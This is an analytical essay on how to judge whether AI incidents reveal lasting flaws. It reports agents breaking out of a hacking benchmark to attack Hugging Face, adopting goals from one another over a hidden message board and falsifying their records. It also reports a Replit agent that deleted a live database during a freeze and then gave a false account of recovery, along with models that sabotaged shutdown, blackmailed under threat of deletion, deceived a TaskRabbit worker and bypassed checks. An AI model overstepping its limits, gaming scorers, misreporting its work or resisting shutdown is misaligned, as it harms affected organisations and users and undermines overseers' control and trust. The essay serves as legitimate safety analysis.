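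On July 5, OpenAI treated the matter as serious. Its staff shut down the package service, closed the weakness that had given agents administrator control, withdrew the shared credentials and told the service's developer about the problem. But they were fixing the software, and the agents still tended to look for such weaknesses when testing resumed. The first of the new runs that outside investigators later studied began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and about three hours later an agent had reached the internet by another route. The leaders handling the response had not realised that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered, although another team had seen the board in May.

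Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19, agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. An alert that day finally led staff to investigate, and they found the link to Hugging Face on July 20. OpenAI disclosed the link on July 21.

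OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter summary on the same day in August. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have". The summary's stronger wording implies that the people who saw the signals had enough information to act.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI named four patterns that contributed to the intrusion: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It compared the reward hacking to that of its boat-racing agent from 2016. During training, agents had increasingly explored parts of their environment that were off limits, and some had earned rewards for it. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward,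 which made similar behaviour more likely.

Persistence has the clearest evidence of the four causes. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board, and OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its customers can use.

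Unauthorised communication probably grew out of legitimate training in which OpenAI had taught agents to delegate work to each other through an official tool. When the company reviewed one training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Somebody who only counted incidents would have missed this rise, so grading by severity would have helped.

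The message board also let agents take on one another's goals. One agent hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers because it recognised in its reasoning that its instructions did not cover those servers. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as permission.

OpenAI also invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 communicated on the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Some refused, and a few considered alerting a person, but none did.

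OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on July 21, that the agents had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. According to the summary of findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), agents had already found a way to produce the flag for any task within four hours. They had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

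In August OpenAI acknowledged the agents' mistake about the scorer, though it still described looking up solutions as a main motive. The two motives overlapped. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. The classifiers judged that about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% were interested in solutions or in other agents' attempts. METR did not check these classifications carefully.

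The motive matters for a forward-looking grade because a successor that steals answers makes a test useless, but one that learns to fool its checker could also hide other failures. About 7% of the transcripts METR studied contained falsified records of what an agent had done. All of these were small, obvious experiments, and METR found very little sign that agents were trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

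METR could not study how the behaviour arose in training because almost all its data came from July 7 to 13. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. METR found errors in that analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. But METR reports that the instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness in each program, so an unclear rule is unlikely to explain the attack.

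### Similar incidents elsewhere

Other organisations soon found their own incidents. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and traced the incidents to six, or about one in 23,500.

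The outcome resembled the Hugging Face case, but the cause was at least partly different. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), the models were wrongly told in their prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests. If a model attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of an exercise, an accurate prompt and a properly closed network may be enough to fix the problem. But the older models carried on even after finding evidence that the systems were real, so the prompt alone doesn't explain their behavior. The newest model involved stopped, so a grader would have been wrong to expect the flaw to get worse with each generation.

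The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tests from July 25 to 28, just after OpenAI's announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as it knew, did no harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and, as Out-Law notes, had not explicitly told them what they must not do there. These runs are not comparable with Anthropic's, so their much higher rate of unsanctioned action does not show that the models had become more dangerous.

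Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Four organisations reported such behaviour within weeks, so a single faulty training run is unlikely to be the cause. However, all four were testing models before release or with some safeguards removed. After the break-in, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public models could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A grade for the same flaw in ordinary use should take this reduction into account.

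### Whether the 2024 and 2026 events share a flaw

The 2024 test and the Hugging Face intrusion both show a model's tendency to use any access it could find when the intended route was closed. In each case, a model could not complete its task as intended and went after the flag instead of reporting the problem. If the 2024 flaw is instead defined as the configuration mistake that exposed the test machine's controls, it has nothing to do with Hugging Face.

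One test of whether two failures share a flaw is whether a single fix would have prevented both. Training models to report a broken task and stop might have prevented both, and OpenAI says it is now expanding such training. Preventing agents from communicating would have made the July attack much harder but changed nothing in 2024, when one model acted alone. Reward hacking and persistence are therefore plausible causes of both events, while unauthorised communication and adopted goals apply only to the one in 2026.

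The agents in 2026 also knowingly disregarded a limit, and OpenAI's account of the 2024 event describes nothing similar. In 2024, o1-preview tried to repair the exercise before going around it and stayed on OpenAI's test machines, so OpenAI could reasonably see its behaviour as troubleshooting. In 2026, many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

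It is also unclear whether the research model inherited the tendency from o1. Willison (2026) suspects that the key to the incident is that the behaviour arose while OpenAI was training a new model. OpenAI found that training sometimes rewarded this behaviour, which supports his view and suggests that the company may have produced the flaw afresh. The forward-looking argument is compatible with this, since a flaw that similar training keeps producing will also appear in successors. But in that case, correcting the old model would not have helped, and OpenAI would have had to change how it rewarded new ones.

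A grader who took "power seeking" seriously in 2024 would have been right about the general direction, because models became far better at hacking and some still looked for unauthorised access when they were stuck. But that grader would have had no basis for predicting a message board or hundreds of agents working together, which did much to turn a small failure into a large one.

### What hindsight leaves out

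Investigators found the signs from May and June by working backwards from the break-in. This makes each sign look like a step towards the break-in and leaves out similar events that did not lead to one. On May 26, for example, agents in unrelated research found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July attack. Without the July attack, few people would have heard of the repository or the note from May 12.

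The o1 card has the same problem. OpenAI mentions in a footnote that its models solved most of their successful hacking exercises through shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen, and it treated these as ordinary solutions. In 2024, a grader would have struggled to explain why one unexpected shortcut deserved a high grade and the others did not, except that the broken exercise gave the model control over more of the test machine.

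Judging the June 27 decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff received and how many came before something serious. OpenAI's reports do not give those numbers. The proportion would not have to be high to justify a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping a run costs $50,000, that a break-in costs $20 million, and that stopping the run would prevent it. Pausing is worthwhile if more than one alert in 400 would otherwise lead to a break-in, even though nearly all the pauses would achieve nothing. If only one in 20,000 would, stopping every run would waste a lot of money, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

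Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is the share of all runs that ended in a break-in. A grader who has just seen a suspicious sign needs instead the share of runs with such a sign that ended in a break-in. That share could be much higher, and nobody has published it.

Some commentators think the signs were clear enough without such figures. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the growing misbehaviour during training was "not that hidden". The trends were in OpenAI's records, but the company measured them afterwards, with monitors it had adjusted to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is useful evidence that the monitors can catch this kind of attack, but OpenAI does not say how often they would also have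 raised false alarms.

Hindsight is less of a problem for the 2024 judgement, because OpenAI published the words "power seeking" long before anyone knew what would follow. But the judgement predicted nothing definite, so it could hardly have turned out wrong. The June 27 advice was at least a decision that later events could test. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the company records the outcomes, it will eventually know how many of these alerts are false alarms.

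## Past alarms that came to nothing or remain disputed

To learn how far to trust a warning, a grader has to start with past warnings, including those that led nowhere, rather than with disasters. Four episodes between 2017 and 2023 caused wide alarm: Facebook's negotiating chatbots, OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, the "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing, and a lie that GPT-4 told in a test. Enough time has passed to check what came of them.

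### What a fair score needs

A claim that one failure foreshadows another should include a date or a condition, such as "once agents can browse the web unaided", because otherwise its supporters can answer "not yet" forever. It should also name the mechanism in the first failure that is supposed to produce the second, and say what would count against the claim. "This chatbot is a taste of things to come" meets none of these requirements. A claim that meets them is "If Facebook keeps rewarding bots only for winning, its bots will be lying to win within five years", which honest bots in 2022 would refute.

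A claim is *borne out* here if the predicted thing happened through the mechanism named. It is *not borne out* if the stated date passed or the stated condition was met without it happening, or if it happened for a different reason. Otherwise it is undecided. The reason matters because a forward-looking grade directs effort at a particular flaw, and fixing that flaw would not have prevented a harm with another cause.

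Most of the claims below had no date and only a hint of a mechanism, so scoring them involves some guesswork about what people meant.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots

*Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, June 2017) described chatbots that haggled over books, hats and balls. Each bot had private values for the items and scored points for what it obtained. The researchers first trained a bot to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then let it practise against another bot with its score as the reward. When both bots learned at once, their messages drifted away from English, which the researchers mentioned only in passing. They therefore let only one bot learn and mixed more imitation of people into its practice.

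Weeks later, Facebook's language-inventing chatbots were world news. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) reported that the Sun asked whether machines were taking over and an Australian channel announced an "artificial intelligence emergency". Many reports implied that Facebook had shut the bots down out of fear. A Facebook spokesperson told the trade publication eWEEK, in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, that the researchers had not set out to study a private language.

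Agents did drift away from English, and other researchers have repeatedly found the same drift when agents learn together and nothing rewards them for sticking to English. But no known loss of control has come from it, despite the claim that secret languages would let machines escape human control.

In early 2026, similar headlines appeared about Moltbook, the platform for AI agents, when some agents seemed to ask for private channels. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the cause was different. These agents were finished models that were no longer learning, and they were probably imitating science fiction and Reddit. Of the three most viral screenshots, two led back to people marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion did communicate without permission,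 but investigators could read their messages. Kahn thinks agents that keep learning while they work together could well develop codes that people struggle to read, but nobody has yet deployed such agents widely enough to test this.

The newspapers largely ignored a more interesting result in the same paper. Some bots pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up as a "compromise" in return for something valuable. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the bots had "learnt to deceive" without being designed to. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) cited this as an early example of a wider pattern. Their best later example is CICERO, which Meta, Facebook's parent company, built to play the strategy game Diplomacy. Meta tried to train it to be honest, but when playing France, it agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to defend England.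 Someone who predicted in 2017 that bots rewarded for winning would keep lying would have been right, at least about games where lying helps.

### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in *Better language models and their implications*. The company withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications", and released a much smaller one. OpenAI was worried about what people would do with the model, so there was no misbehaviour by the model to grade, but the company similarly inferred a worse future from a mild present. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, listed the feared uses as fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media.

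Academic researchers were mostly unimpressed. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that many considered the model nothing special and the secrecy a bid for publicity.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, its staff watched public forums where they expected misusers to gather. Some people there discussed misuse but seemed to lack the skills for it, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed much of the talk to media coverage of OpenAI's own warning. They concluded that the threat from less skilled people was not as immediate as they had thought, though they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

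The low misuse OpenAI found is weak evidence that the fear about GPT-2 was unfounded. The full model was not public while OpenAI was monitoring for misuse, so the precaution may have worked. The years since the full release in November 2019 are a better test. No large campaign built on GPT-2 has come to light in that time, so the fear was not borne out for that model.

The alarm about GPT-2 was more accurate as a forecast about later models. Solaiman and colleagues expected somebody to build an easy public service for producing text in bulk, which would help people with little skill to misuse it, though they did not say when. OpenAI itself opened such a service in 2020, and in May 2024 it reported that five covert influence campaigns had been using its models. The misuse had therefore come about in roughly the way they expected. But OpenAI found no sign that its models had given those campaigns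 a meaningfully larger audience, so it is still undecided whether the misuse has effects that would justify a serious grade.

### Bing's Sydney

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers in February 2023. Within days, users found that long conversations could bring out a hostile or infatuated persona called Sydney, the product's internal code name. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its hidden instructions, that its rules mattered more than not harming him. It urged Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and soon limited each conversation to five. The threats, which Sydney could not have acted on, mostly stopped.

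Roose wrote that he feared such systems would learn to persuade people to do harmful things, and might one day carry out dangerous acts themselves. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, called Sydney a warning shot and expected its successors to be better at manipulating people and making plans. Neither gave a date or identified which of Sydney's traits later systems would share.

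Events resembling both fears have since occurred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and families have sued the company over suicides that followed long exchanges with ChatGPT. In July 2026 AI agents broke into a real company. But the flattery came largely from training on users' approval, the break-in came from agents that would not give up on a task, and neither involved a hostile persona.

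Experiments match the threats more closely. In one, a model blackmailed a fictional employee after reading about his affair in an email. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK's AI Security Institute, object that the experimenters had closed off the model's other ways to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would do this unprovoked.

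One problem from the Sydney episode may have persisted. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, and Microsoft had said something similar about Sydney two years earlier. The Sydney case remains undecided because Microsoft never published a full account of what went wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether the two problems have the same cause.

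### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In March 2023, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 mentioned that the model had lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The test came from ARC Evals, which later became METR. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* gives a redacted transcript that is less dramatic than most retellings.

In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, and that it should hire a human to open an account with a puzzle-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250. Since the model had no browser, a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what was on the screen.

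The model offered $20, and a worker opened the account. Logging in required another puzzle, which the model planned to hand to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a reminder that the worker could solve puzzles. After solving one, the worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and invent an excuse, then claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved the next puzzle and received a five-star review and a 10% tip. By then the puzzle had expired, so the model never logged in.

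Retellings have erred in both directions. Futurism reported that the model had been prompted to hide that it was a robot, but the transcript shows that the model produced that idea itself. Summerfield and colleagues correctly point out that a researcher chose TaskRabbit and did the browsing. They also wrote that the transcript was not public, which left open whether somebody had encouraged the lie. The published version shows no sign of this, though the researchers redacted their opening prompt, and a false name like "Mary Brown" somewhat invites a model to pass as a person.

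The AI Incident Database lists the test as Incident 498 and names the worker as the harmed party. A grade based on present harm could hardly be above Negligible. But Park and colleagues treated the lie as evidence that language models can reason their way to deception, and warned that deceptive systems will be more likely to escape human control.

GPT-4 was far from being able to survive and spread without help. Later in 2023, ARC Evals tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks related to this ability, and they completed only the easiest. When asked to steal a student's password, a GPT-4 agent researched a different person with the same name and then kept clicking the wrong part of a web page.

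As predicted, models have continued to lie to reach goals in experiments. One that managed a fictional share portfolio traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. According to Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*, such behaviour was still rare outside the laboratory in 2025, and it was unclear whether it would lead to harm. Even the agents in the July 2026 intrusion showed little sign of trying to deceive people. It remains undecided whether such lying would lead to loss of control.

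The more practical fear, that software would get past a check meant for humans, has partly come true without any lying. *HLL* (2026) tested agents on ten types of CAPTCHA. In one set of results, GPT-5.4 averaged 70%, solving every puzzle of five types but only about a quarter of those of two others. An agent that can solve a puzzle itself doesn't need to mislead a worker, so training GPT-4 never to lie would not have prevented this.

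### Choosing the record after the fact

These four episodes are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose people raised 40 alarms over a decade, of which 10 were borne out, 20 were not and 10 are undecided. Someone choosing four of them to support a view could report any success rate from 0% to 100%. Even with the full list, the rate would be 25% if the undecided cases count as misses, 33% if they are left out and 50% if they count as hits.

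A single episode can also be counted either way. The Facebook experiment counts as a false alarm if judged by the secret language, but as a justified one if judged by the feigned interest in worthless items.

People also forget most alarms that fade, which makes past alarms look more reliable than they were, but they keep retelling embarrassing ones like Facebook's, which has the opposite effect. An alarm that leads to a quick fix can look false afterwards because nothing happened.

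Accounts of what people intended also change. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November 2019 that OpenAI had chosen a staged release of GPT-2, starting in February. MIT Technology Review dates that policy to May, when the company "revised its stance" on withholding the model. The difference is small, but it affects whether the later releases count as part of the original plan or as a reversal of the decision to withhold the model.

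Vague claims are the easiest to defend after the fact. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that the issues with large models would "grow, rather than diminish". Nearly any new problem would confirm that, and almost any forecaster could have predicted the same from the growing use of AI. A claim deserves credit only if it correctly predicts something a generic forecast would have missed.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, gave a better warning because it named a testable mechanism. It argued that training models to act as agents would give them goals based on succeeding at tasks, which they might pursue in unintended ways. If heavily trained agents had reliably stopped at barriers, that would have counted against the claim. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander presented the July 2026 break-in as a textbook example of this mechanism, and OpenAI's findings about its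 training broadly agree. But Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he was judging his own prediction. He also dismissed the objection that the agent had only done what it was told, on the grounds that misalignment "was always going to work" that way, though an agent that disobeyed would surely have counted as misaligned too.

Dismissals of alarms should be tested in the same way as the alarms themselves. According to Transformer, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2019 that fears about systems deceiving people and avoiding shutdown to protect their goals "would only be relevant in a fantasy world". Models have since done both in the laboratory, so the remark now looks wrong, although researchers mostly produced the behaviour in artificial scenarios. His later argument that customers and regulators would press companies to get rid of misaligned systems has not been settled.

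Summerfield and colleagues suggest a solution to the selection problem, drawn from research on apes. In the 1970s, scientists who hoped to teach apes language collected impressive anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee that signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. The equivalent for AI would be a register where people record each alarm when they raise it, with its mechanism and deadline, so that the count includes alarms that are later forgotten.

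### Dismissed warnings and hard problems

Some sceptics accept that people have brushed aside worrying behaviour, and that doing so with a powerful enough system would be catastrophic, but they deny that past failures show alignment to be technically hard. Microsoft curbed Sydney within days, and xAI dealt with the problem quickly when its chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. ChatGPT's flattery was a predictable result of trying to please users, and since some models flatter much less than others, developers evidently have methods that work. These sceptics see carelessness and commercial pressure as the main dangers.

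Reward hacking is the example usually given in reply. Developers knew before release that o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 cheated on tasks. The cheating annoyed paying customers, so the companies had a strong reason to fix it, but they could not do so in time. They also often suppress one unwanted behaviour without understanding its cause, which leaves similar behaviours in place. Avoiding all such failures before release might be extremely hard, even though no single one looks extremely hard to fix.

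The sceptics can answer that companies would have fixed reward hacking sooner if they had made it a priority, and the low rates of cheating by some of the newest models in tests support this. How high the standard has to be remains in dispute. Microsoft could let Sydney misbehave in public and then correct it, but none of these four episodes tests Dung's claim that such trial and error would be too dangerous with a much more capable system.

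The dispute matters less than it seems for a forward-looking grade. A flaw that nobody bothered to fix can do as much harm in a successor as one that nobody knew how to fix, so the estimate of whether a flaw will persist should include both possibilities. They call for different responses, though, because a high grade might shame a careless company into acting but won't supply a missing method.

### What the record supports

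None of the four episodes confirms the most alarming claim made about it. The secret language and the misuse of GPT-2 itself were false alarms, and the claims about Sydney and the TaskRabbit lie remain unsettled. Narrower claims held up better, since bots rewarded for winning kept lying in games and people did use later models for propaganda.

That is too little evidence to calculate a success rate. Park and colleagues collected examples of deception, and Summerfield and colleagues criticised the methods of experiments, but neither group checked a full list of past alarms against what happened next. Until somebody does, the record of earlier alarms gives a grader no reason to mark a new one up or down. Repeating the failure under varied conditions and testing the next model for it would give better evidence of whether the flaw persists.

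## A deleted database and the question of disposition or error

A grader has to ask whether a system has a lasting flaw before asking whether that flaw will persist in later systems. A single event rarely settles the first question. For example, in July 2025 an AI agent at the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing, then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data.

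### The Replit deletion

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was posting about his trial of it. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had instructed the agent not to change any code without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to alter the live system. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data anyway.

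Even the grade for present harm depends on which account a grader reads. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries, describes permanent data loss. If Fortune is right that the data was recovered, the lasting harm was small.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act.

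These changes deal with only part of what went wrong. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include a model's training and the software around it. Contextual factors include the task and the tools the agent can use. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. At Replit, an agent doing development work had access to live data, which is a contextual factor. It also ignored the freeze and misinformed its user. Ezell and colleagues would look for the source of those cognitive errors in the system or the context.

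Separating the databases makes the same behaviour much less dangerous on Replit's service, whichever model runs there, but it doesn't change any tendency the model may have to disregard a freeze. A forward-looking grade therefore has to treat the database access and the tendency as separate flaws, because a successor could have either without the other.

### Mistakes can be dispositions too

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, classifies a bad action as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if it did harm without realising it. The Replit agent's false claim about the rollback could be either. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes, but the agent may not have had access to that page.

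Whether a model knowingly broke a rule is a separate question from whether its failure was a disposition or a one-off error. A model that misreads the same kind of instruction every time has a disposition to make that mistake. A model might also knowingly break a rule once, under conditions that rarely recur. A grader can use recurrence to estimate how often to expect the failure, while knowing whether the model understood the rule helps predict how the failure will change with capability. A more capable successor should misread fewer instructions, but better understanding won't stop it from breaking rules it already understands.

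*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be bad at aiming, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians did not. In the second case, better aim would make the drone more dangerous. The essay places many file deletions by coding agents in this second category, since the agents are able to leave files alone. A reader objected that this stretches "misalignment" to cover any departure from ideal behaviour, including ordinary software bugs. This is a fair objection to the word, but a grader can avoid the word and ask whether the failure would become more or less likely if the system were more capable.

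### Repeating the situation

The most direct test is to put the agent back in the same position and see what it does. This requires the full record of messages and a copy of the files as they stood at the time. Even then, the rerun may differ because the agent may have used outside services that have since changed. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning. The public record of the Replit case is mostly Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies, which are not enough to rebuild the session.

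Suppose an investigator could recreate the situation, ran it 300 times and saw no deletion. If the chance of a deletion in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The investigator can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. When no run has a deletion, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives about the same limit.

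At a million uses a day, a deletion rate of up to one percent means up to 10,000 deletions a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take about three million test runs without a deletion. These figures hold only if every use resembles the test. If only one use in a thousand involves a freeze and a live database, the limit falls from 10,000 deletions a day to ten.

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found break-ins in six, which shows how rare a serious failure can be. At that rate, 300 runs would include no break-ins about 99% of the time, and an investigator would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A clean result from a few hundred runs therefore rules out a frequent disposition but is very weak evidence against a rare one.

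The interpretability company Goodfire has a method for finding rare behaviour with far fewer runs. It compares a model before and after a round of training and exaggerates the difference as the model writes each word. Behaviour that normally appears once in a million samples can then become common enough to notice. Because the exaggeration changes the behaviour's frequency, the method can show that a tendency exists but not how often users would encounter it.

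Rerunning one incident also gives no information about failures nobody has seen yet. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, treat the deletion of an important database as a known kind of failure, which a developer can plan for. They ask how likely the next run is to produce a new kind. The classic estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 1,000 runs produced 12 kinds of failure that each appeared once, the estimate is 1.2%.

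Li and colleagues add a correction for developers who keep checking the results and stop when the results look good enough. Each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak, so a limit calculated for a fixed number of runs will be too optimistic. Their method gives a limit that holds however often the developer checks the results.

### Changing one thing at a time

If the failure does recur, the next step is to reword the instructions, since wording can strongly affect what a model does. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The rate of sabotage depended on how clear and forceful the instruction to allow shutdown was. Oddly, the models obeyed that instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions,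 than when it was in the user's message.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown, which looks like self-preservation, came from treating the task as its main goal. The resistance stopped when the researchers made clear that allowing shutdown took priority.

Rewording the instructions can also be inconclusive, because telling a model outright not to misbehave may suppress the behaviour whatever its cause. A fair test therefore removes only the suspected confusion. A failure that disappears under clearer wording can still deserve a serious grade, because users will keep writing unclear instructions. Lemkin's freeze instruction may well have been ambiguous to the agent, but his later instructions to another agent could be just as ambiguous.

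Investigators can test whether a model gains something from a bad action by removing the incentive for it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes this test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Investigators asked the model to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change. The library already contained many errors, which blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors.

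When the investigators then reduced the number of errors, the rate of workarounds fell smoothly, as one would expect if the model was avoiding work. They also asked the model about the situation as if another party faced it, and it never recommended leaving the errors alone. This counts against the rival explanation that the model mistakenly thought it should leave them alone.

In another case from the post, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The prompt had told it to consider what the situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals, and without that instruction the rate fell to 18%. The post lists the instruction among its benign explanations, and it clearly contributed a lot to the behaviour. But 18% is still a high rate for blackmail, so the instruction cannot be the whole explanation.

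An investigator can also keep the temptation and change the setting. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated often in puzzle games, and instructions did little to stop it. When the investigators had it play against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. A grader should expect such a tendency to carry over to successors working on puzzles and benchmarks, but with less confidence to work that visibly involves a person. An investigator could test the Replit agent in the same way by varying the kind of database, the length of the session and whether the data looked real.

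The post lists ten alarming behaviours, for each of which investigators found a more innocent explanation than the obvious one. The cases were chosen to make that point, so the list cannot show what share of alarming behaviour is innocent. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper on the same kind of investigation, provides six test environments in which models do something alarming, so that investigators can practise finding out why.

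### Reading intentions into transcripts

The model's written reasoning is often the quickest source of ideas about what went wrong. Kimi K2's reasoning included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, which prompted the test with fewer errors. But ideas drawn from this reasoning still need to be checked against the model's behaviour. Redwood Research describes agents that give nonsensical excuses for stopping early, and finds it hard to tell whether the agents believe them.

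Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers slipped models a hint to the answer. Models often switched to the hinted answer but mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20–30% of those cases. Some people interpreted the omissions as attempts to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often a model would leave something out by chance, so there is no baseline for judging whether the figure is suspicious.

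A model's later account of an accident is even weaker evidence, especially when it answers a leading question. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked the Replit agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent's replies called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part" and attributed it to panic over empty query results. Headlines repeated this confession, though most of it was already in Lemkin's question.

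Lemkin may have prompted the confession much as trainers prompted the chimpanzee Nim's signs. Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They say this research relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has an unclear theory, and describes models in terms of beliefs and desires that the results don't justify.

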